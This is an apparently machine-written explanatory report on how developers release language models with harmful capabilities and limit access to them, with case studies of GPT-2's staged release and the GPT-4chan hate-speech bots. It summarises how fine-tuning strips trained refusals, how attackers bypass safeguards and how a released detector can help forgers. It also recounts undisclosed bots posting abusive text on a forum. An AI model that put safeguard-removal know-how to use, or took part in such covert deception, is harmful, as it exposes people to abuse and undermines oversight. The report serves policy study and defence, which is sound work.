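# Responsible Release of Language Models with Harmful Capabilities: Who Should Be Denied Access, and When

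## Ways to release a language model and ways to refuse access

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text, including computer code. Releasing one means letting people outside the organisation that built it use it. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, publish it as a file for others to copy, or choose an arrangement in between. The choice matters most when a model can do serious harm, for example by writing abuse in bulk or finding exploitable flaws in software. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, smallest version first, while it studied the possible harms. In 2022 the maker of GPT-4chan, a model that wrote hate speech, let anyone download it.

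Developers have mostly decided alone how to release their models and who gets access. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (May 2022) proposed a review board that would develop shared norms for giving outside researchers access to large models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) found that there was still no standards body for model release. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.

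### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its training data and code often stay private, so it is usually less open than the common label "open source" implies.

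Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. It changes the model's behavior for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital can fine-tune a general model to handle medical notes better, and a troll can fine-tune a polite model to be abusive.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, which builds the safeguard into the weights. It can also put safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and logs that staff can search for signs of abuse. A downloaded copy lacks these surrounding safeguards, and although it keeps the trained refusals, fine-tuning can undo them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples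 is enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write the examples itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

### Six levels of release

Solaiman sorts releases into six levels, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose every part is public. For refusing access, it matters at each level whether the developer can identify a user, monitor use, turn down a request and withdraw access. In the table, an API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another.

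| Level | What outsiders get | Identify the user? | Watch the use? | Refuse a request? | Withdraw access? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected samples of output | No outside users | No outside use | Refuses everyone | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller versions or limited access first, more later | Depends on the form of each stage | Depends on the form of each stage | Depends on the form of each stage | Only until the weights are out |
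| Hosted | A web page or app that runs on the developer's computers | Yes, if it requires an account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A channel for requests from the user's own software | Yes, by account | Yes | Yes, and it can cap their number | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | At most at the moment of download | No | No | Only from people without a copy |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | No | No | No | Only from people without a copy |

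Staged release follows a timetable that the developer may not be able to keep. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Gating, where the developer approves users one by one, can also be used at different levels of access, and its effect depends on the level. The developer can revoke a user's access to a hosted model, but can't stop an approved researcher who has downloaded the model from sharing the file. Solaiman therefore calls gating unreliable for downloads, though still a barrier.

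Release options largely form a gradient, since each step towards openness makes outside research easier. But a provider's ability to refuse access drops sharply between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line at the same place. Even with an API, the provider's control is incomplete. Attackers still get past the safeguards of leading models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a closed model through its API can override its safety training. However, the provider of a hosted model can close an account when it notices misuse.

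Being allowed to download a model does not make a person able to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides usable access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and skill) and utility (whether the model works well for the person's purpose and in their language). At the paper's early 2025 prices, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the servers, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. DeepSeek v3, also open-weight, needed $256,000 worth of processors. Most popular closed models had a chat page that anyone could use free within limits, so an abuser with no skill and no money was better served by them.

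Cost is still a poor way to restrict access. People can rent processors by the hour, and a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 already ran on a personal computer. Nobody chooses whom the price keeps out, so it stops underfunded universities as well as underfunded criminals.

### Why a download cannot be recalled

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. Access is broader, users can customise the model more freely, and they can adapt and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot rescind access, and cannot monitor or moderate use.

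Suppose a developer releases a model's files for download and learns a week later that fraudsters are using it. The developer can delete the files from its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same, which stops new downloads from those places. But people who already have copies can keep them and share them through peer-to-peer networks. The developer cannot see who is running these copies, because they run on machines it does not own. It can publish a corrected version, but the fraudsters have no reason to install it. It can still try to limit misuse by people who run the model through a commercial hosting service, since the service knows which models it serves and could agree to moderate them.

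The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual abusers, though motivated people can find copies saved or posted elsewhere. Licence terms seem less effective. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. Because copies cross borders easily, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

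The same five properties are the case for openness. A hospital that runs a model locally never has to send patient records to a technology company. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat an experiment years later on the identical model, which a closed provider might have retired by then. Some legitimate work needs a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a simulation of human behaviour that had to include toxic speech. With a closed model, one company also decides for everybody what the model may say. But a developer can still open a closed model later, and it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

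### Marginal risk

Permanence matters only if the released model increases harm. The usual measure is marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as how much open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen adds very little risk. The marginal risk is much higher for an image model that strangers can fine-tune to make sexual pictures of a particular person, because doing the same in Photoshop took skill.

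Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the existing risk without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. This left the added risk unproven but did not show that it was small. When they applied the method themselves, they found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without consent and low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws.

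The conclusion about software flaws is dated. It rested on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not change this. Zhang, writing in mid-2026, cites Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from the public because of its cyber capabilities. Mythos is a closed model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

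A deeper problem with the measure is that the baseline moves. Once a model is released, its capabilities become part of the baseline, so the next, slightly stronger model seems to add only a little risk. The same report warns that these small steps can add up to a large increase in total risk even when each release looks acceptable. Comparisons between developers are also unreliable, because one laboratory may assume the user is an unskilled amateur and another may assume a trained chemist, which gives them different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the method as a rule for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risk, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

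### Four meanings of denying access

Denying access to a dangerous model may mean barring certain people from using it, barring everyone from using it for certain purposes, withholding the dangerous ability from everyone, or delaying access for everyone.

To refuse access to particular people, a provider needs to know who is asking. It can demand identity documents, block whole countries or admit only organisations it has checked. *Asymmetry by Design*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, bases access to AI tools used in cybersecurity on their risk. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage the distribution of medium-risk ones and give some defenders priority, and deny high-risk ones by default to everyone except selected defenders. Such restrictions can wrongly exclude people with a good purpose because of their nationality or employer. Solaiman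 and colleagues add that hand-picking users can miss useful contributors.

Refusing a use means giving a person access to the model but declining particular requests. Developers do this with trained refusals and filters, but a harmful request and a legitimate one can be worded identically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats, which both a defender and an attacker would want to know. Requests to search code for flaws pose the same problem, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) uses the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the problem that measures that stop abusers also burden other users. A patient abuser can also break a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations.

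A developer that withholds a dangerous capability from everyone does not need to distinguish between users. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to remove that knowledge from a finished model, or decline to release the model. Tse and colleagues rate filtered training data among the most durable defences for open weights because fine-tuning cannot restore what the model never learned, although a user can still supply the missing knowledge in documents. Defenders and medical researchers lose the capability too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes the strictest limits. It would give access to the most capable systems only for a legitimate need, with identity checks, logs and the possibility of revocation, and it would bar anyone from building or deploying systems above a certain ceiling, whatever the access rules.

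Delaying a release means everyone waits longer for the benefits, but it allows time to look for problems and prepare defences. Developers often combine delay with choosing who gets access. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened it more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, present this as good practice.

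A developer can refuse certain people or certain uses only while it controls access to the model, so neither kind of refusal works once someone has downloaded the weights. Delaying a release is temporary by design. Only a capability missing from the weights remains unavailable for some time after they are public, and how long depends on how hard someone works to restore it.

### Whom a refusal is meant to stop

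The range of possible abusers is wide. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts those who might steal a model's weights into five tiers, which Zhang summarises. The lowest tier is amateurs. The second is a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, the third is criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth is the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, and the highest is the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

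Ranking actors on a single scale hides the fact that someone can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Zhang's own scheme, a master's project at Tsinghua University that went online in August 2026, describes an actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible |
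| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months |

The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making the nerve agent sarin.

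Zhang works through two invented profiles. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone for several months with a shared university laboratory and almost no money. The other is a group of five criminals seeking a quick payoff, with rented equipment and a fair budget but little knowledge of their target. Zhang uses the profiles to design tests, since the researcher would want help with planning and the criminals would want facts. The profiles also show how attempts to refuse access could fail. A vetting scheme that trusts university affiliations would let the researcher in. The criminals plan only days ahead, so they would probably not complete an application process and would use whichever model had the fewest checks on access.

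Developers' policies are rarely this specific. Zhang read twelve companies' policies and found one, from the start-up Magic, that described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several described no actor. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, though they have the least control over their models after release.

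Sorting actors into groups is of limited help when a model's weights are open. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, but point out that these groups supply one another. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model, which everyone else, including ordinary users, then only has to download.

Refusing access affects the most and least capable actors differently. A state agency that a developer turns away may try to steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025, but casts doubt on whether data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A login page or a deleted download link is most likely to deter casual abusers. Zhang's scheme covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear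 weapons, but not hate speech. Someone who wants to flood a forum with abuse would need little more than the lowest tier in any row of the table, provided someone else has already built the model.

### Deciding in advance who gets what

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) argue that developers should decide in writing, before releasing a model, who should get which kind of access. When they wrote in November 2024, several companies had safety frameworks that tied precautions to a model's capabilities, but hardly any had a procedure for making that decision. For example, OpenAI mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties in its 2023 framework but gave no criteria for trust.

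The proposed remedy is a document called a Responsible Access Policy, which starts from a grid of access styles and user groups. The styles include chatting with the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its weights and changing them. The groups are the public, governments, research organisations and trusted evaluators such as the government AI safety institutes. The developer should test what the model can do under each style, since a model that is harmless in a chat window may be harmful after fine-tuning. It should also assess each group's goals, skill, time and resources. A finished policy might give a safety institute the weights, trusted researchers a fine-tuning service and the public a chat page.

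The developer should then commit in advance to when it will grant a group a style of access ("roll-forward") or take it away ("roll-back"). This commitment should cover the tests it will run, the results that would count as significant, and who is accountable for the decision. The developer should not release any style of access without a clear argument that doing so is safe, and it should review its decisions as uses and technology change. If the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest closely monitoring a group's use of the model through a secure API for a sustained period. They urge special caution about downloadable weights because roll-back is impossible once they are released.

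They also take seriously the harm of denying too much access. Shutting out safety researchers delays the work that would make later models safer, and shutting out the public prevents good uses and concentrates power over the technology. But they give no number or other test for how much risk is too much. The policy would also depend on a company's willingness to bind itself, and they concede that a company may prefer whichever arrangement brings in the most paying customers. Even if a company kept every promise, its promises would cover only its own models. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one developer may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent after hardly any evaluation.

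## GPT-2 in 2019: delaying release in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish its largest version. The model was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a few lines of text for a page or more. When OpenAI gave it a made-up news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story in the same style and added a fictional biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz.

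GPT-2 is very weak by the standards of 2026. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on subjects well covered in its training data, such as Brexit. The case matters because OpenAI released the model in four stages, with time between them to look for signs of harm.

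### Four sizes in nine months

A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. The larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more coherent text. In February OpenAI published only the smallest version and withheld the other three, along with the training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment and set no timetable, promising only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. In May it adopted a plan to release each larger version in turn.

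| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| 20 August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

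OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and both sets of figures appear in accounts of the release.

In its announcement, OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, traces how this worry grew inside the company. A senior staff member recalled colleagues saying that the model should not be released before the US midterm elections in November 2018. Around the turn of the year, the same person used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good the output had become.

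OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly for fear of misuse, but staff told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic. They expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted laboratories to get used to withholding models while little was at stake. They also wanted to be first, and expected Google to publish in the normal way. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned generating realistic long articles as an exciting use for a related design. These motives make the decision harder to judge, because a precedent could be worth setting even if GPT-2 itself was harmless.

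### Early access for chosen researchers

In May OpenAI began to share the two largest versions with outside partners. By August it had named four. Cornell University was studying how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying use by extremists. The University of Oregon was looking for biases in the output, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether GPT-2's text could still be detected after fine-tuning. OpenAI had to approve each project, and the licence barred partners from using the model for anything else or passing it on. Partners received the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the report that OpenAI published with the third stage and revised for the fourth.

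Everyone else, including nearly all academic AI researchers, had to wait for the public release. A team at the University of Washington applied for earlier access. Its leader, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that OpenAI offered a demonstration page for the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any way to change how the program picked each word. The program chose only among the most likely next words, which makes text unnaturally predictable and easy for a detector to spot. The team wanted to study text that was harder to detect, the kind a real forger would produce, so it decided to build its own model.

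### What the studies measured

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, asked people how credible they found news stories written with GPT-2. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), a later article on this research, they recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and ran the survey on three dates because they were testing three sizes of the model. In the first round, on 24 July 2019, one group of 125 people read a real New York Times story about North Korea, and three other groups of 125 each read stories that GPT-2 had continued from a two-sentence prompt.

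In one cohort, 72% of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the Times. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest version 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the largest version. But OpenAI had itself published the 774-million-parameter version in August, and using it as the baseline left out the larger increase from 6.07 to 6.72.

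To imitate a disinformation campaign with human staff, a person generated text with GPT-2 and selected the samples behind the survey's 72% figure. The result is therefore a fair estimate of what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 as an assistant, but much weaker evidence about text produced in bulk with nobody checking it, which was the danger OpenAI had stressed in February. Also, readers who find a story credible have not necessarily changed their opinions.

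Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Automatic detectors had low accuracy on this text, though the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any group wanted to, or that the output would recruit more people than the propaganda such groups already wrote.

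Such adaptation was also cheap. Shevlane quotes estimates by researchers at the software company Salesforce that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while fine-tuning BERT, a Google language model of the same period, to answer questions about a text cost $3.

OpenAI trained an existing language model to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages, and the resulting detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time. That is too low for a detector working alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five flags in six are false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, and noted that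 fine-tuning lowered the detector's accuracy further.

The detection work found that text from larger models was harder to detect, which gave some support to delaying their release. It also found that training a detector on a larger model's output made the detector more accurate and more robust, so there was some reason to give researchers that output. In May, OpenAI released sample texts from all four model sizes, without the weights of the larger ones. The company acknowledged that publishing the detector carried a risk, because a forger could use it to check which texts would escape detection.

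OpenAI also watched for misuse of the versions it had already released. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases. This was the most direct evidence from the staged release, but it was limited. Once people had downloaded a model, OpenAI could find only misuse that someone discussed or exposed. The evidence also came mostly from weaker versions, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

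### The dispute over withholding

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman in The Gradient, was the fullest contemporary defence of withholding the model. Zelikman worried mainly about astroturfing, the creation of fake grassroots support. Someone had flooded a US regulator with comments against net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and the campaign was exposed because the comments were nearly identical. GPT-2 could write any number of short comments that all differed. Long articles that contradicted themselves would matter less, since fake news had never needed to be consistent.

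Zelikman conceded that somebody would probably put an equivalent model online within months, and that the governments and corporations with most to gain could build their own. Zelikman still argued for withholding the model because the delay would give lawmakers some opportunity to respond and force researchers to debate release while a mistake would still do limited harm. Zelikman also suggested giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract for defined research, much as OpenAI began to do in May.

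In February, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but objected to how OpenAI had done it. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers without a rigorous assessment to support it. It had also let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. Academics could not check the alarming claims or work on defences. EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academic researchers full access, and doubted that any single organisation could judge the ethics of its own work objectively.

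EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. A security researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. With GPT-2 there was no maker to tell or repair to wait for, and in February OpenAI had not set a release date. EFF argued that no finite delay would reduce the risk, because powerful institutions would build similar models while the public understood them less well.

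EFF was right about the evidence available in February, since the Cornell and Middlebury results came months later. Its argument about delay is less convincing, because time could help even without a fix if people used it to study detection and misuse, and some did. In its May plan, OpenAI also stated the intention to publish that EFF had found missing. The plan did not settle who should judge the risk, because OpenAI chose the partners and interpreted their findings.

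Many researchers disputed the premise that GPT-2 was new enough to be dangerous. One joked on Twitter that it was now dangerous because its perplexity on a standard test was 0.8 lower than the previous record. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On that test, drawn from Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48 against the previous best of 18.3. But on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word that makes sense only in light of a longer passage, it scored 8.6 against a previous best of 99. The skill LAMBADA tests is closer to what a forger needs. The joke still pointed to a real difficulty for staged release. Because research advances in small steps, a laboratory that singles out its own model as the dangerous one seems to be advertising it. Shevlane found that researchers heard OpenAI's warning as a claim for scientific credit.

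The researchers Shevlane interviewed had deeper disagreements. A senior researcher at a large company could not imagine a model that would do more harm than good, because models are knowledge and knowledge benefits the world. Shevlane replies that a model is also a tool, which anybody can use even though researchers understand little of what happens inside it. Others accepted that misuse was possible but considered it the government's problem, because governments, unlike scientists, have power over abusers. A US researcher argued that the remedy for misuse is to stop the use itself, which is beyond the research community's reach. That argument is reasonable about punishment, but a laboratory that holds the only copy of an expensive model can plainly affect who uses it.

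Researchers who wanted access also argued that many people should test the model, because no single paper can explore everything a model does. A doctoral student at Berkeley made this case to Shevlane but acknowledged that once open testing has shown that a model can be misused, it is too late. OpenAI's policy staff had a different objection. One said that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how the model might be used to topple governments in East Africa, and that the company needed disinformation experts for that.

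### Copies before the final stage

OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce its work. Shevlane puts the computing cost of one training run at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and the data came from the public web. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

The first rival to attract wide attention was Grover, which Zellers's team announced with the Allen Institute for AI in late May. It specialised in fake news, writing articles to match a headline and web address supplied by the user. In tests, people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team also built a detector and argued that researchers needed the generator to make such defences. It published the training code but sent the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. Zellers vetted applicants largely by looking up their names on Google.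 In September the team released that version to everyone.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. The work had taken about 200 hours and some $43,000 of computing, which Google had given him free. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail than the company had published, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of far more powerful AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it mattered whether laboratories could take their time over releasing a model without being ridiculed. This persuaded Leahy at once, and he withheld the weights of his model, which turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

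The delay effectively ended on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third stage, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version in *OpenGPT-2* and offered the weights for download. Gokaslan and Cohen were graduate students at Brown University who had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not obtained access. Their copy scored slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version on most tests and better than the second largest. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, most of it on experiments that brought no improvement. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could make the copy for under $10,000. *OpenGPT-2* argued that the model was easy to copy, although OpenAI's strategy depended on it being hard.

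In September Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users choose a style, including that of an online conspiracy theory forum. The company asked users not to promote violence or hate, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

Google's cloud-computing service supported all four projects. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted papers that showed off its own chips, which for a while were by far the easiest hardware for training such models. A company that sells computing power may therefore have a commercial reason to help people copy a capability whose release the developer is trying to delay.

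Several companies did cooperate. Hugging Face trained its own model and promised not to release a larger one before OpenAI did. AI21 Labs thought the danger was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights. Shevlane suggests that companies found restraint easier than universities did because they review papers before publication and can tell staff to hold something back. The companies also worried about bad press.

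### What the delay bought

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2. The Brown copy came just over six months after the announcement. OpenAI's last stage came almost eleven weeks after that, and withholding the largest model in the meantime denied nobody access to a similar one. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give others an example of a complete staged release, though a senior employee admitted that the copies had influenced the decision to publish.

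The delay probably prevented little harm. OpenAI found no real misuse of the smaller versions, and by November it had no strong evidence of misuse even though a nearly equivalent copy of the largest version had been public since August. This evidence is suggestive at best, because covert use could have gone unnoticed. If GPT-2 had been dangerous, staged release would have failed just as quickly, because the only barrier was the cost and effort of training the model again.

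OpenAI gained a modest amount of research and a change in release habits. In April 2019 a member of its policy team had warned a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. By November they had at least some evidence on credibility, propaganda and detection. According to the same senior OpenAI employee, Google and Microsoft later withheld the weights of their own large language models, Microsoft because of the risks of text generation. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Its staff had worried about surveillance, but the early release showed them that CLIP could also steer other programs to generate pictures, a use they had thought about less.

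Refusing researchers access also worked against the delay, because it led both the Washington team and the Brown students to build their own models. OpenAI avoided this conflict with GPT-3 in June 2020 by offering the model through an API, which let outsiders study it without receiving a copy. Training GPT-3 had also taken more than 100 times as much computing as training GPT-2, so replication was much slower.

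## GPT-4chan in 2022: a hate-speech model offered for download

By 2022, anyone could download a capable language model instead of having to copy a withheld one. The research group EleutherAI had published the weights of GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest GPT-2. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from one of the most hateful forums on the internet and called the result GPT-4chan. He used it to run bots on the same forum without telling its users. On 3 June 2022, he published a video about the project and made the weights available for anyone to download.

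Training the model, deploying it on unsuspecting people and releasing it to the public were separate acts, and Kilcher could have stopped after either of the first two. His critics objected to each act on different grounds, though few objected to the training.

### Training on /pol/

4chan is an anonymous message board whose "Politically Incorrect" section, /pol/, is notorious for racism, antisemitism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had published an archive of 3.3 million /pol/ threads, containing 134.5 million posts from June 2016 to November 2019. 4chan deletes old posts permanently, so researchers could not otherwise have read them. Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on one pass through the archive, following the model's fine-tuning guide. The project took him about three months, according to the fullest account of the affair,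 *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy*, which Stanford doctoral student Andrey Kurenkov wrote for The Gradient (2022).

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a larger model, but customers could use it only through OpenAI's API. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) cites a tweet by Kathryn Cramer, a data science student, who told Kilcher that OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3 and that GPT-J was his workaround. This was a critic's guess about his motives, but EleutherAI could not have stopped him, because it had already released GPT-J's weights publicly.

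Other researchers had used the same kind of text to help detect hate speech. Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw (2020), in *4chan & 8chan embeddings*, turned more than 30 million /pol/ messages into word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and released them for free. These embeddings can help a filter recognise coded insults, but unlike GPT-4chan they cannot generate posts.

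Kilcher suggested a use in detection too. In his model card for *GPT-4chan*, the page that documents the model, he proposed measuring how probable a piece of text is under GPT-4chan and under the original GPT-J, and comparing the two:

score = log P(text under GPT-4chan) − log P(text under GPT-J)

A high score means the text is more typical of /pol/ than of general writing. Kilcher called his first experiments promising but gave no figures. The score also measures resemblance to one forum, which is not quite the same as toxicity, so it could be high for harmless forum slang and low for a politely worded racist essay.

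*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) found a use for /pol/ text that does not involve a hateful model. The researchers had a language model rewrite pairs of /pol/ messages to remove the abuse and keep any facts. They then fine-tuned Flash 8B, a small Google model, on the cleaned text, and it correctly answered 92% of quiz questions about those facts. It also picked up the forum's human style. A second model, asked to spot machine-written replies, missed 31% of them, against about 4% before the fine-tuning. Replies that are harder to detect would also be useful to a bot operator, so cleaning the data did not remove every possible misuse.

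### Thirty thousand posts without disclosure

Kilcher started with one bot and then added nine. The ten bots posted about 30,000 messages over two 24-hour periods, roughly a tenth of all posts on /pol/ in that time, as Mellor (2022) reported in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*. Kilcher routed them through a service that made them appear to be in the Seychelles, and users named the poster "seychelles anon". Some suspected a government agent or a team of people, while others insisted that the replies were too good for a bot. The bots' habit of posting blank messages gave them away. Real users often post a picture with no words, and the model had learned to leave out the words but could not add a picture. Users kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher switched his off.

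Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, called this an experiment on human beings without their knowledge or consent. She added in *Decision to Post*, a discussion Cramer opened on the model's Hugging Face page, that many of the forum's users were teenagers, that people were known to become radicalised there, and that no ethics board would have approved the plan.

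Kilcher told The Verge that the project was a "prank" (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile*, 2022). He argued that users of /pol/ expect bots and foul language, so the posts had no effect on them beyond some puzzlement. He also said he was just a YouTuber, implying that the rules for university research did not bind him. He was right only in the narrow sense that no ethics board had authority over him. But his claim that the posts did little damage does not answer Oakden-Rayner's main complaint, which was about consent. An experimenter needs consent even for a harmless study.

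The damage is uncertain. Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, thought that the bots had reinforced the forum's opinions and might have pushed somebody over the edge, but nobody measured whether they did. Cramer tried the model's public demonstration four times with harmless tweets and got offensive text three times. She estimated from this that about 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few for that estimate, although Kilcher himself had praised the model for capturing the board's offensiveness.

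Kilcher could have run the same bots without releasing the weights, and he pointed out to his critics on Hugging Face that the site had played no part in the experiment.

### The claim that GPT-4chan was more truthful

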